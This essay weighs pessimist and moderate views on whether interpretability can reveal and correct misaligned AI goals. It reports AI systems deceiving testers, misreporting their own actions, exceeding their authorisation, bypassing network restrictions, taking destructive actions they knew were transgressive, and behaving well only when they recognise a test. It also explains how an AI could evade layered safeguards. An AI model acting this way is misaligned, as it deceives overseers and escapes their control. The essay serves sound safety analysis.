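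Another objection is that much of what an AI learned in pursuing its old goal may not help it pursue a new one. A chess player usually has about 30 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead means considering around 730 million (30<sup>6</sup>) sequences. A strong program avoids most of them because it has learned which moves tend to win. If someone changed its goal to finishing the game with as many pawns as possible, much of that knowledge would lead it to the wrong moves, and it would have to learn again. An AI redirected towards human values might likewise have the right goal but little idea of which actions serve it in the long run. It would then be less capable than a rival's system that kept its original goal, and the rival would have less reason to make the same change.

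Changing an AI's goal also requires choosing a new one, and Yudkowsky considers two options in item 24. The first is an AI that wants exactly what people would want if they thought it through, which he thinks is too complicated to get right on a first try. The second is a corrigible AI, which accepts correction without sharing human values. He thinks corrigibility conflicts with the reasoning that makes a system capable, and compares it to training a system that has learned arithmetic to answer, as a special exception, that 222 + 222 = 555. The exception might hold on the training problems and fail on new ones.

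Experiments on current models offer some support for Wentworth. When researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" inside a Claude model, the model usually went on to reason about ants. But they swapped a concept within one train of thought, and nobody has located a lasting goal to swap. In the experiment with the Spanish passage, the model answered questions as if the language were French but kept writing in Spanish. Similarly, a model whose goal was only partly replaced could describe the new goal while acting on the old one.

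Even if a repair worked on the system researchers had studied, Soares doubts it would keep working on a more powerful one. In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, a 2023 post, he compares the first theory of how AI systems think with Newtonian mechanics, which passed every test for a long time but failed at high energies. Physicists could observe that failure and revise their theory. He thinks that if a theory of AI first fails on a system able to overpower people, nobody will be left to correct it.

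### What training changes without anyone reading it

The technical premise assumes that developers need to know what is inside a model to change what is inside it. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope deny this. Belrose introduced what she called the white box argument in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). She and Pope developed it later that year in the essay "AI is easy to control", which put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Belrose later co-wrote the study showing that autoencoders trained with different random seeds learn different features.

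They do not claim that people understand neural networks. They argue that the training algorithm has access to every weight and adjusts each one according to its effect on the error. Take a neuron with weights 2 and −1 that receives the inputs 3 and 4, so it outputs 2, when the right output was 3. The squared error is 1. The algorithm calculates how fast that error would change with each weight:

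$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i}=2(\hat y-y)\,x_i$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is the input that weight *w<sub>i</sub>* multiplies, *ŷ* is the neuron's output and *y* is the right output. The slope is −6 for the first weight and −8 for the second, so the error falls fastest if both weights rise in that proportion. Raising each weight by 0.02 times the size of its slope gives 2.12 and −0.84, and the output becomes 6.36 − 3.36 = 3. The calculation doesn't require knowing what either weight is for. There is no such method for changing a person's mind, so people have to rely on arguments, rewards and punishments.

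Belrose concludes from this that if a model had a secret plan to kill people, training would tend to dismantle it, because the weights that held the plan could do something that lowered the error instead. In a reply to Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), she denied that the argument depends on future AI resembling a language model. She thinks it holds wherever developers align a system by optimising its internals.

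In his reply to the essay, Soares said that having the weights is a reason for hope, but that the slow pace of interpretability undermines that hope. Pope responded that Soares had "completely misunderstood the point", since the white box argument has almost nothing to do with interpretability. Pope was right about that, but Soares's other objections don't depend on the misunderstanding. Soares compared trained models to squirrels bred to reproduce well, and said their failure to invent birth control tells you little about what they would do if they became clever enough to invent it. Pope answered that training differs from evolution in the ways that explain why evolution turned out as it did.

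The dispute can be settled only partly without the analogy. The slopes in the formula depend on the error, and the error depends only on what the model does in training. Suppose one model warns users about overdoses because it wants them to live, and another because it wants good grades from people who like warnings. If they behave identically on every training example, they have the same error, and nothing in the training signal favours the first. Belrose's argument works for a plot that does nothing useful in the network, but not for a bad goal that produces the good behaviour, as in the second model, because removing that goal would raise the error.

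Belrose replies that internalising a goal means little more than continuing to pursue it in new situations, which makes it a question of how networks generalise, and researchers already know a fair amount about that. Pope adds that human values are easy for a network to learn and to connect to its decisions, so he expects an AI to become aligned before it is capable enough to destroy civilisation. Soares is certain that an AI will be able to work out what people want, but he thinks this argument confuses that ability with caring about what people want.

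He illustrates the difference with an AI trained to reproduce the thinking of the mathematician John von Neumann. It might do this perfectly and then conclude, as von Neumann would have in its place, that it is evidently not human, that strange beings are trying to use it, and that it should work out what it really wants before helping them. Von Neumann never had reason to reach that conclusion because he was human.

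Neither side has evidence from the systems they disagree about, but their disagreement changes what interpretability is for. If Belrose and Pope are right, developers can shape goals without reading them, and if their tools found a bad goal, they could train the model further. But training until the tools show nothing wrong also rewards a model for thinking in ways the tools miss. If Soares is right, good behaviour in training is weak evidence of a good goal, so developers have to read the goal directly because they can't infer it from behaviour. A second pessimistic response, *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, adds that people who can read and rewrite every weight still can't control what an AI thinks about.

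### Whether a bad reading would make developers stop

The political premise starts from item 4 of Yudkowsky's list, where he guesses that five others will be able to destroy the world two years after the leading developer can. In the chat he described a possible sequence in which DeepMind gets this ability first. If nobody steals its code, another company gets it a year later and perhaps also holds back. A year after that, the technology reaches less careful companies, hobbyists and intelligence agencies that steal from one another.

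If each of those five others had a 90% chance of holding back, and they decided independently, all five would hold back about 59% of the time. If a convincing reading of a bad goal raised each chance to 99%, all five would hold back about 95% of the time. A reading could therefore be very valuable even if nobody could use it to repair the model. But a rival who had trained a different model could argue that the reading didn't apply to theirs.

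OpenAI had to make a much smaller version of this decision in 2026. On 28 September it said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October, because internal tests showed that the model did not meet its safety and alignment standards. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, did not accurately disclose what it had done in some tests, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on disclosure to users and staying within its authorisation. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model tried to use external tools even when this could create safety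 risks, though it had become less likely to give up on hard tasks.

These behavioural tests compared what the model did with what it was allowed to do and what it said it had done. The press reports don't mention any feature, probe or verbalizer. So the decision is evidence that a leading company will hold back a finished model because it deceives people, but not that developers would act on an interpretability result.

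Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra also had a commercial cost. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5 the same day, just before OpenAI's annual developer conference. The cost was limited, though, because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier and gave up only an improvement to a product customers already had. It plans to keep the underlying model and train it further with reinforcement learning.

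OpenAI was also under unusual pressure to be careful. Hundreds of its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test that summer. Training of its most advanced models was on hold after an agent bypassed restrictions on internet access. Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop the company from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee had scheduled a hearing on rogue AI for the same week. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the decision was due to the test results and how much to the courts, Congress and the press.

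Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had both called for slower development, but that month both companies were still launching or preparing models. This would make sense if each company wanted to slow down only if the other did too. Byrnes thinks this kind of competition would leave him worried even if controlling AI turned out to be technically easy.

Holding back Astra was also easier because the model misbehaved where testers could see it, and a model that behaves well when it notices a test would be a harder case. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda recalls that Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to be 0% misaligned in Anthropic's evaluations, until interpretability work helped to show that it had realised when it was being tested. The strictest test of the political premise would be a model that had passed every behavioural test and looked profitable,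 with only a pattern in its activations as evidence against it. No developer has publicly had to decide whether to hold back such a model. Soares has predicted that developers who realise they have dangerous capabilities will either train against their transparency tools and carry on, or see that they are in deep trouble and slow down a great deal. Allowing for the second possibility is a real concession, because a convincing reading might then provide the time that item 26 assumes nobody will have.

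### How far behind the field is

Even a long pause helps only if researchers use it well. In 2021 Yudkowsky predicted that Olah would get far too little done far too late, because he expected AI to advance faster than alignment research. In the same answer he said that the alignment progress of the next several years, combined with the AI that would exist by then, "results in everybody dying very quickly". He doubted that more money would help, since he thought it tended to produce more low-quality work. A year later he wrote that spending a billion dollars on AI safety would produce mostly noise.

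He and Soares nevertheless want somebody to spend a billion dollars on interpretability. They argue in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that outsiders could scale it up more easily than MIRI's own research, because proven researchers could move into it and a grantmaker could tell good work from bad. In a note, they add that a foundation funding interpretability would avoid the nearly impossible task of "giving money to weirdos", which they consider the central problem in funding daring science. Their support is therefore based partly on how easy interpretability would be to fund well, and it doesn't imply that the work will be finished in time.

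They don't say how they arrived at their guesses that the field has 0.1% as many people and 0.01% as much money as the effort to make AI more capable. The headcount also depends heavily on who is counted. Someone who trains probes to catch harmful requests at an AI company might count as an interpretability researcher, an engineer or both.

The guesses are still useful for judging scale. The two shares imply that the average interpretability researcher gets a tenth as much funding as the average person working on capabilities. If the world spent $300 billion a year on making AI more capable (an invented round figure), interpretability would get $30 million, and a billion dollars would pay for 33 years of work at that rate. A careful count could easily change the shares by a factor of five, but interpretability would still be a tiny part of the total.

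The wide range in their guess about progress is a much bigger problem, because the value of a short delay depends on it. If a leading developer stopped and had only Yudkowsky's two years before others caught up, a field that was 1/50th of the way would have to become about seven times as advanced each year, and a field that was 1/5,000th of the way about 71 times. Sevenfold growth is very hard to imagine, though a large research programme with AI assistance might get part of the way, but seventyfold growth is not something a developer could plan on. Amodei's target, that interpretability should reliably detect most problems in models by 2027, makes sense only if the field is much further along than either end of the range, or if detecting most problems requires much less than MIRI's "big problems" do.

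### When understanding speeds up the competition

Better interpretability might also make the deadline come sooner. Soares worries in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023) that researchers who understand how a network works may see how to build a more capable one. In his answer to Belrose and Pope, he says that someone who can see inside an AI will notice wasteful parts of its design, such as work it does twice, and that developers will then switch to better designs. He expects this to happen well before anyone understands networks well enough to align them.

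Soares still supported the research, and guessed in 2023 that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. He thought the field needed to grow and that openness helped. He proposed that researchers eventually share their most powerful insights only within a network of people, spread across organisations, who had promised not to use them to build more capable AI. He also said that anyone who wants AI research kept private should worry about ordinary capabilities research long before interpretability. Others shared his concern, and *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, also from 2023, names Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan among the researchers who had argued that the field was not entirely harmless.

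Several commenters on Soares's post thought the danger was small. One had seen only two papers in which interpretability led to better language models, both from the same laboratory. But the commenter had heard from others that this might change. Most improvements had come from trying out many designs, and as models become more expensive to train, researchers may turn to interpretability to choose which designs to try.

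Another commenter thought secrecy would do more harm than Soares allowed. Tools improve because thousands of people use them, complain about them and fix small things, as happened with cars and with the software researchers use to train networks. The commenter would accept AI capabilities arriving six months sooner if that meant anyone could easily look inside their own models.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how useful partial understanding is. Suppose that without extra investment, dangerous systems would arrive in 10 years and the understanding needed to align them in 20. Investment brings the understanding forward to 12 years, but its side effects bring the dangerous systems forward to 8. The gap shrinks from ten years to four. Moderates would call this a large gain, because they think partial understanding would help catch some dangerous models. A pessimist who thinks nothing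 short of full understanding would prevent disaster sees only a catastrophe that comes two years sooner. Even that pessimist would favor the investment if governments or companies will stop building more capable systems for at least those four years. This is why Soares says that achieving alignment through understanding requires people to stop work on capabilities in the meantime, even as that work becomes easier and cheaper.

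## How much assurance moderates think interpretability must give

Moderates and pessimists can agree about what an interpretability tool does and still disagree about whether it is good enough. Pessimists ask whether the tool could show that a superhuman system has no goal that would lead it to kill people, while moderates ask whether it improves the odds of aligning the weaker systems that developers will build first, and whether those systems could then help align the stronger ones.

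Yudkowsky, a pessimist, doesn't demand certainty that an AI is safe. He says he would accept a less than even chance of it killing more than a billion people. When Neel Nanda, a moderate, tried to define "highly reliable" protection, he suggested a far stricter standard of a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. But Nanda thinks methods that fall well short of that figure are still worth having, while Yudkowsky thinks developers aren't on course to meet even his own looser standard.

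Pessimists do value partial progress. Paul Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center at the time, answered Yudkowsky's list in June 2022 with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). One of his points of agreement was that people who think the situation looks hopeless should try to raise the log odds of success, and shouldn't plan for an imaginary world in which alignment happens to be easy. If *p* is the probability of success, then

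$$\text{log odds}=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Work that raises *p* from 1% to 2% adds about 0.7 to the log odds, as does work that raises it from 50% to 67%. This helps explain how Yudkowsky and Soares can want somebody to spend a billion dollars on interpretability while expecting it to fall short. The two standards still lead to different decisions, because the same gain in log odds adds 17 percentage points to the moderate's chance of survival and only one to the pessimist's. The pessimist therefore has much more reason to look for a way to stop people building superhuman systems at all.

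### Learning before the attempt that counts

Christiano thinks powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, and that nobody has a plan for aligning them that would probably work without major revision. He also thinks companies will be able to sell valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure won't force them to solve it.

Christiano and Yudkowsky both think developers have to succeed on the first try with a system that could kill everybody, but they disagree about what researchers can learn beforehand. Christiano complains that Yudkowsky often goes from the need to succeed on the first try to claiming that nobody can learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. He writes that researchers can measure their progress because they can build toy versions of alignment failures and have standards for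 interpretability that they can't yet meet. He concludes that the danger makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but not so much harder for scientists.

If he is right, a tool that finds a bad goal in a weak system also lets researchers experiment by changing the training and checking whether the goal comes back. Yudkowsky would reply that the worst problems stay hidden until systems learn to look aligned on purpose. Christiano answers that researchers can study that kind of deception in advance. He argues that people die if researchers fail to solve it, whatever the other problems are, and that solving it would let researchers see those problems and work on them. This argument is sound, but it assumes that researchers will have time between solving deception and facing the problems it was hiding.

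Christiano's other main hope is that by the time AI systems can double the pace of AI research, they can also greatly speed up alignment research. He originally wrote that they would make human contributions to alignment obsolete well before they understood much of the world better than people do. He withdrew this claim after a commenter objected that it set a very high bar, but he still thought the AI contribution might be large compared with the human one.

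The doubling had not happened at Anthropic by September 2026. According to the company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model is far from able to replace its researchers, and internal measures don't show AI producing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. So the period when Christiano expected the most help is still to come.

Christiano called Yudkowsky unreasonably pessimistic about interpretability and mostly ignorant of the state of the field. He agreed that the problem looks hard and that many people are too optimistic about it, and said he might have sympathised if Yudkowsky had claimed moderate rather than high confidence. His main complaint was that Yudkowsky objects to particular ways of using the tools, such as training against them, when future researchers can choose other ways. Christiano stated most of his disagreements without arguing for them, so his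 list is better as evidence that an informed person can reject Yudkowsky's confidence than as a refutation.

Christiano also wrote that "Alignment hopes, like alignment concerns, can be disjunctive", meaning that several approaches could each be enough. If three independent approaches each had a 30% chance of working, at least one would work about 66% of the time. But the approaches may depend on the same condition. Suppose all three need AI to advance gradually, which has a 50% chance, and each works 60% of the time if it does. Each still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls to 47%. So interpretability doesn't have to solve alignment alone, but it helps most if it can succeed where the other approaches fail.

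Members of DeepMind's alignment team reached a similar position two months later, in comments that Victoria Krakovna collected. Several of them addressed the three items on Yudkowsky's list most relevant to interpretability.

| Item | What Yudkowsky claims | Ratings in the comments | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Nobody knows what is going on inside large networks | One agreed, two mostly agreed, one called it unclear | Researchers may come to understand much more, if they have time |
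| 26 | Learning that a weaker system plans to kill people doesn't let anyone build a stronger one that doesn't | Four mostly agreed | The knowledge would still be extremely useful |
| 27 | Training against detected thoughts also selects for thoughts that are harder to detect | One agreed, one mostly agreed, one was not sure | Training might produce an aligned model instead |

Krakovna noted that people often agreed with an argument as Yudkowsky had stated it but disagreed about how much danger it implied, and that it would have been better to score the two separately. Item 26 is a clear example. One commenter wrote that if interpretability conclusively showed that an existing prototype was trying to kill people, this would massively change the conversation among researchers, companies and governments. Another hoped that overseers could use interpretability during training to prevent a medium-strength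 system with such a plan from ever existing. A third acknowledged that this depends on item 27 being wrong or avoidable. The group concluded that its own work should include expanding interpretability research and testing how much training selects against interpretability in practice.

### Most problems, most of the time

Dario Amodei set a more definite target in April 2025. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he described a "brain scan" for AI models that would be highly likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power and weaknesses that let users trick the model. Developers would scan a model, train it to correct whatever they found, and scan it again, as a doctor might use an MRI before and after prescribing a drug. He expected such scans to become a key part of how Anthropic tests and releases its most capable models. The company's goal for 2027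 was that interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems".

Amodei's estimates also imply that the full version could arrive years after the AI systems that need it most. He would bet strongly that interpretability will become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. But he thought that AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, three to nine years earlier. He hoped that chip export controls would give democracies a lead of one or two years over China and that they could use part of it for interpretability, but this would close only some of the gap.

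He accepts this because he doesn't think success is "an all-or-nothing matter". Put simply, the moderate standard is that every advance in interpretability makes it easier to diagnose a model's problems, and so raises the chance that powerful AI goes well. The medical comparison makes this standard look slightly better than it is, because training a model until its scans look clean might make its problems invisible to the scanner, which treating a tumour doesn't do.

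A few weeks later Nanda criticised the reasoning behind hopes like these, which he used to share. The reasoning is that a deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its thoughts, so interpretability is a realistic route to very reliable safeguards, or even the only one. Nanda thinks people who argue this way notice the flaws in behavioural tests but don't look for equally serious flaws in interpretability. Superposition and errors in the tools rule out very confident conclusions even if the model isn't trying to hide anything. Proving that a model contains no deceptive mechanism is harder still, because nobody can say whether understanding 99% of it, or even 99.99%, would be enough.

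One reader suggested a way around this. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out any deception in the rest. Another researcher replied that the best explanations so far account for no more than 20–50% of the tiny parts of models that they describe. Nanda added that even the 99.9% might be a very long list of rules that make sense individually, and that he didn't know what might emerge when they were combined.

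Nanda therefore doesn't expect interpretability or behavioural testing to provide highly reliable safeguards for superintelligence without a breakthrough. In his view, that leaves people three options: they can choose not to build it, rely on weaker AI systems to find better methods, or release it without reliable safeguards and "roll the dice". Pessimists could agree with most of this, but Nanda is less sure about the long run, because he can't predict what large numbers of AI systems doing research might discover, and he thinks such systems may well exist before superintelligence does.

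For those earlier systems, Nanda recommends combining many imperfect methods. Developers can read a model's written reasoning, or edit it so that the model thinks it has concluded that nobody is testing it. They can put the same question to many copies of a model that can't coordinate and look for inconsistent answers. They can also set traps that are likely to make a model with bad intentions reveal them. Interpretability would add a signal whose mistakes differ from those of the other methods, but it is probably not his first choice for these systems.

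A commenter gave a good reason to rank interpretability higher. Experiments that ask a model about its hidden goals have gone well, but those models had little training in what to say about themselves. Companies work hard to make commercial chatbots seem friendly, so a chatbot's answers may become less trustworthy while its internals remain comparatively reliable evidence.

In a July 2025 interview with Wiblin, Nanda said that a tool that picks up 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time should help people "muddle through", as long as they use other methods too. Such a tool would show any given concept about 81% of the time. If a plot involved three suspicious concepts and the tool missed each independently, it would show at least one of them more than 99% of the time, which might be enough to start an investigation, but all three only 53% of the time. This is very good for catching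 plots, provided the model thinks in concepts the tool can pick up.

### Useful results or full understanding

In late 2025 Nanda's team changed its research to match his view. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that the team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to problems where it could test its progress directly. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them by how accurately they rebuilt activations with a given number of active features. It now considers that way of judging them a mistake, because nobody knew what a smaller but still substantial error implied about understanding a model. It learned far more by trying the autoencoders on practical tasks, where they often performed poorly.

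The team now recommends choosing a task on which success would be evidence of progress towards safety, trying the simplest method first, and developing a more complicated one only if that fails. Its main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 0% for misalignment on Anthropic's tests because it recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction in the activations that represented this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them.

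By the moderate standard, this was a success. A safety test of a commercial model had stopped working, and researchers who understood the model very incompletely partly repaired the test before release. The repair falls far short of verifying that the model is aligned, because they only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, and nobody knows what the rate of misbehavior would be if they had removed all of it. The team also warns about tasks that resemble the real problem only on the surface. For example, a lie detector that responds only when a model explicitly thinks "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still fail against strategic deception.

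The change of course drew criticism from people who wanted deeper understanding. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would work within ten years. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, argues that interpretability researchers take on the extra work of studying model internals and then have to compete with methods that skip it. It contends that projects that raise a score survive, while those that only produce understanding disappear.

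In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao of OpenAI defended, as his personal opinion, the older aim of fully understanding neural networks. One of his reasons is diagnostic. He compares the pragmatic approach to finding a bug by making a program print messages as it runs, which reveals a little at a time and can mislead. Full understanding would be like using a proper debugger, which can show all at once that several assumptions were wrong. He thinks this matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, as when a model may or may not be scheming.

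His other reason is that future systems will probably be very different from present ones, and developers who know why an alignment method works have a better chance of knowing when it will stop working. Without that understanding, they are like someone who fixes software by switching settings until the problem goes away. Soares has a similar fear, that theories which hold for weak systems will fail on strong ones, but Gao is much more hopeful that researchers can do something about it.

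Gao also disputes the claim that the ambitious programme can't measure its progress. Researchers can isolate the circuit they think performs a task, replace everything outside it with average activations, and check whether the model still performs the task. A well-known circuit found in 2022 for one simple behaviour included more than two dozen attention heads, with more than 1,500 channels in total. For behaviours of similar complexity, Gao's group now finds circuits of about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison is less direct because the group trains new models designed to be easier to understand. Gao also reports that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests devised so far. His next target is a fully interpretable GPT-1, a language model from 2018.

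One commenter wanted Gao's work to continue but thought full human understanding was impossible, because AI systems absorb more of the world's detail than any person can hold. The commenter asked why the work shouldn't also be called pragmatic if it aims only to answer particular questions more reliably. Another commenter made what may be the best argument for Gao's side, which is that pragmatic methods are limited because they find a warning signal and then select models that don't trigger it, whereas someone who understands why a model went wrong can correct the cause. That commenter thought the ambitious work might take ten years and a lot of help from AI, but still considered it promising.

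The moderates therefore disagree about which kind of research to favour, though each camp wants the other's work to continue. Gao's programme could eventually meet something like the pessimists' standard but has a long way to go. The pragmatic programme already produces useful results, but its supporters don't claim it will ever be enough for superintelligence.

### Layers that fail together

Pessimists answer the case for many imperfect methods by pointing out that safeguards only add up if they fail for different reasons. Suppose developers use *n* safeguards, and safeguard *i* misses a plot with probability *m<sub>i</sub>* when the system isn't specifically evading it. Let *q* be the probability that the system understands the safeguards well enough to evade them all at once. Then

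$$P(\text{missed})=q+(1-q)\,m_1 m_2\cdots m_n$$

Three safeguards that each miss 10% of plots would together miss only 0.1% if *q* were zero. If *q* is 5%, they miss about 5.1%, and adding a fourth equally good safeguard reduces this only to 5.01%. If *q* is close to one, the number and quality of the safeguards hardly matter.

There are reasons to expect *q* to rise as systems become more capable. Researchers publish descriptions of their probes, traps and monitoring methods, and developers train language models on published text. The fast gain in ability that Yudkowsky expects would raise *q* further. One commenter on Gao's post described a worst case in which an AI encrypts its thoughts and complies with every evaluation until it's too late. In that case, ten clean results could give a developer no more assurance than one.

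Nanda largely accepts this about superintelligence. He gave more than a 0.1% chance that one could slip something past people who believed they understood it almost completely. He values the layers because he thinks early transformative systems will be much easier to evaluate and control. Researchers in AI control, who try to get useful work from models that may be hostile, go further and prefer safeguards that would hold even if a model were trying to evade them, mostly by limiting what the model can do. Such limits lower *q* for weak systems, though they too depend on people correctly judging what a system can do.

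Christiano doubts that early AI systems will be able to undermine each other's oversight in the way Yudkowsky describes. He expects their internals to be so messy that they will have to judge one another by behaviour, much as people do, instead of reasoning about each other's code. He also thinks developers can train AI systems to raise convincing objections to one another's proposals, even if none of them wants safety. His argument is most convincing for systems not far above human level, which are the systems moderates expect to need it for.

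Much of the dispute is therefore about whether AI systems will become useful for alignment research before they become capable of advanced deception. In 2022, members of the DeepMind team identified this question as one of the cruxes behind their own disagreements. The evidence from 2026 is somewhat unfavourable to the moderates. Models already recognise many tests without mentioning it, which can undermine several kinds of behavioural test, and Anthropic has not yet seen AI double the pace of its research. But recognising a test is much easier than evading every safeguard, and researchers discovered this silent recognition partly with interpretability tools.

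### What a "low" risk rating rests on

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". For its reasons, it refers readers to its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. The report argues that Anthropic's models probably don't have strong hidden abilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe unknown misalignment that would affect a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely". It adds that Anthropic's safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model did have such misalignment.

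The rating is therefore about harm. A model with a bad goal could still deserve it if the model were too weak to act on the goal or the safeguards would stop it. This argument doesn't require anyone to have read the model's goals, and none of the eight main claims in the *Risk Report* concerns interpretability specifically.

Anthropic supports the "very unlikely" claim with four arguments. It considers severe hidden misalignment unlikely given its experience with earlier models, somewhat unlikely given experiments with deliberately bad training, somewhat unlikely given how it trained these models, and unlikely given its tests of them. None of these judgments is as strong as the conclusion, so the conclusion depends on combining them, which raises the pessimists' question of whether the layers of evidence are independent. If models behave well because they recognise tests, both the record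 of earlier models and the tests of the current ones will look reassuring for the same reason. Anthropic lists this as a limitation of its assessment, saying that awareness of being tested may be more common than it believes.

Interpretability is mostly used here to check whether the tests mean what they seem to mean. Its role has grown quickly. An Anthropic risk assessment listed "exploratory" interpretability investigations among the reasons for thinking that a model couldn't undermine its evaluation, and Anthropic later described its use of the tools on Claude Opus 4.6 as an experiment. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that its tool revealed cases in which Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and that independent methods confirmed the findings. With Claude Mythos 5,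 Anthropic used interpretability to show that the model knew some of its reckless or destructive actions were transgressive as it carried them out.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also had AI agents audit a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with their tool did better than the alternatives, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. This matters because the teams that found a planted objective in 2025 all had training data, which nobody would have in useful form if a goal had arisen by accident. The agents' success is the most encouraging recent sign that overseers might be able to find a goal nobody described to them, although this goal was also planted.

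For its newest models, Anthropic applies the tools to the transcripts of its automated behavioural audit, in which a model goes through thousands of simulated scenarios. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how far some internal state influenced the model. A score of 6 or more means that the tools connected the state to a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post from November, lists the share of transcripts that reached this level for treating the situation as a test:

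| Model | Share of audit transcripts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model achieved the best scores to date on this same audit, which the company calls its most comprehensive alignment test, and adds that the testing still has limits. In more than a third of the audit's transcripts, the model's belief that it was being tested seems to have shaped a substantive choice.

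Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much this matters. Suppose an audit finds bad behaviour in 1% of transcripts. If the awareness made no difference, 1% is the right figure. If it prevented all bad behaviour in 36% of transcripts, and the model would otherwise have misbehaved there as often as in the rest, the true rate is about 1.6%. If the model recognised exactly the situations in which it would have misbehaved, the true rate could be as high as 37%. A model that thinks a scenario is fictional might also behave worse than it would in reality. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size in the report on Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's researchers had measured the effect in Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing the awareness, so they know how to make at least part of such an estimate.

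Outside evaluators didn't fill the gap. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and concentrated on how much the model could speed up AI research. METR says its summary doesn't attempt to assess whether the model has particular alignment properties. Anthropic commented that external tests were consistent with its findings, but it was referring to AI research, not alignment.

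The rating has also changed in response to incidents rather than interpretability. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still described the alignment risk of the company's strongest publicly available model as "very low". On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised this to "low" because of increased uncertainty after the company disclosed incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. The incidents revealed a problem that Anthropic's combination of tests and tools had not led it to weigh heavily enough. The moderate approach requires changing the rating in response, which works as long as the incidents that reveal the problem are survivable.

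### Who changed their minds

Nanda and his team have reversed their position most clearly. They had hoped that sparse autoencoders would provide a readable account of any activation, but gave this up partly because the reconstruction error showed no sign of disappearing and simple probes had done better. Networks also often compensate when researchers disable a component, which makes it hard to learn what the component does. Meanwhile, more capable models had begun to show hints of scheming and other behaviour worth studying directly. The team lost some hope of full understanding but became more hopeful that interpretability could be useful without it.

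The same sparse autoencoders had made Segerie more hopeful. Amodei wrote in 2025 that several recent breakthroughs, especially on circuits, had convinced him that the field was on the right track. He also wrote that people "can't stop the bus, but we can steer it". He already wanted export controls to buy time for interpretability, but he now puts more weight on slowing down. By September 2026, Anthropic was introducing Opus 5.5 as its first release since it called for pacing the frontier.

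Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares has announced a comparable change, although Yudkowsky has spoken more mildly about alien concepts than he did in his list. They predicted that interpretability would produce interesting results but would not let anyone read an AI's goals. This has held so far, but it is only modest evidence that they are right, because a moderate could have made the same prediction for 2026.

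Christiano's deeper complaint in 2022 was that Yudkowsky's record can't be assessed because his predictions apply only after some later point. He argued that if Yudkowsky's intuitions had twenty years of evidence behind them, they should produce better forecasts than other people's, and he offered to make competing predictions on any questions Yudkowsky chose. Yudkowsky's Manifold question is one such forecast that other people can check.
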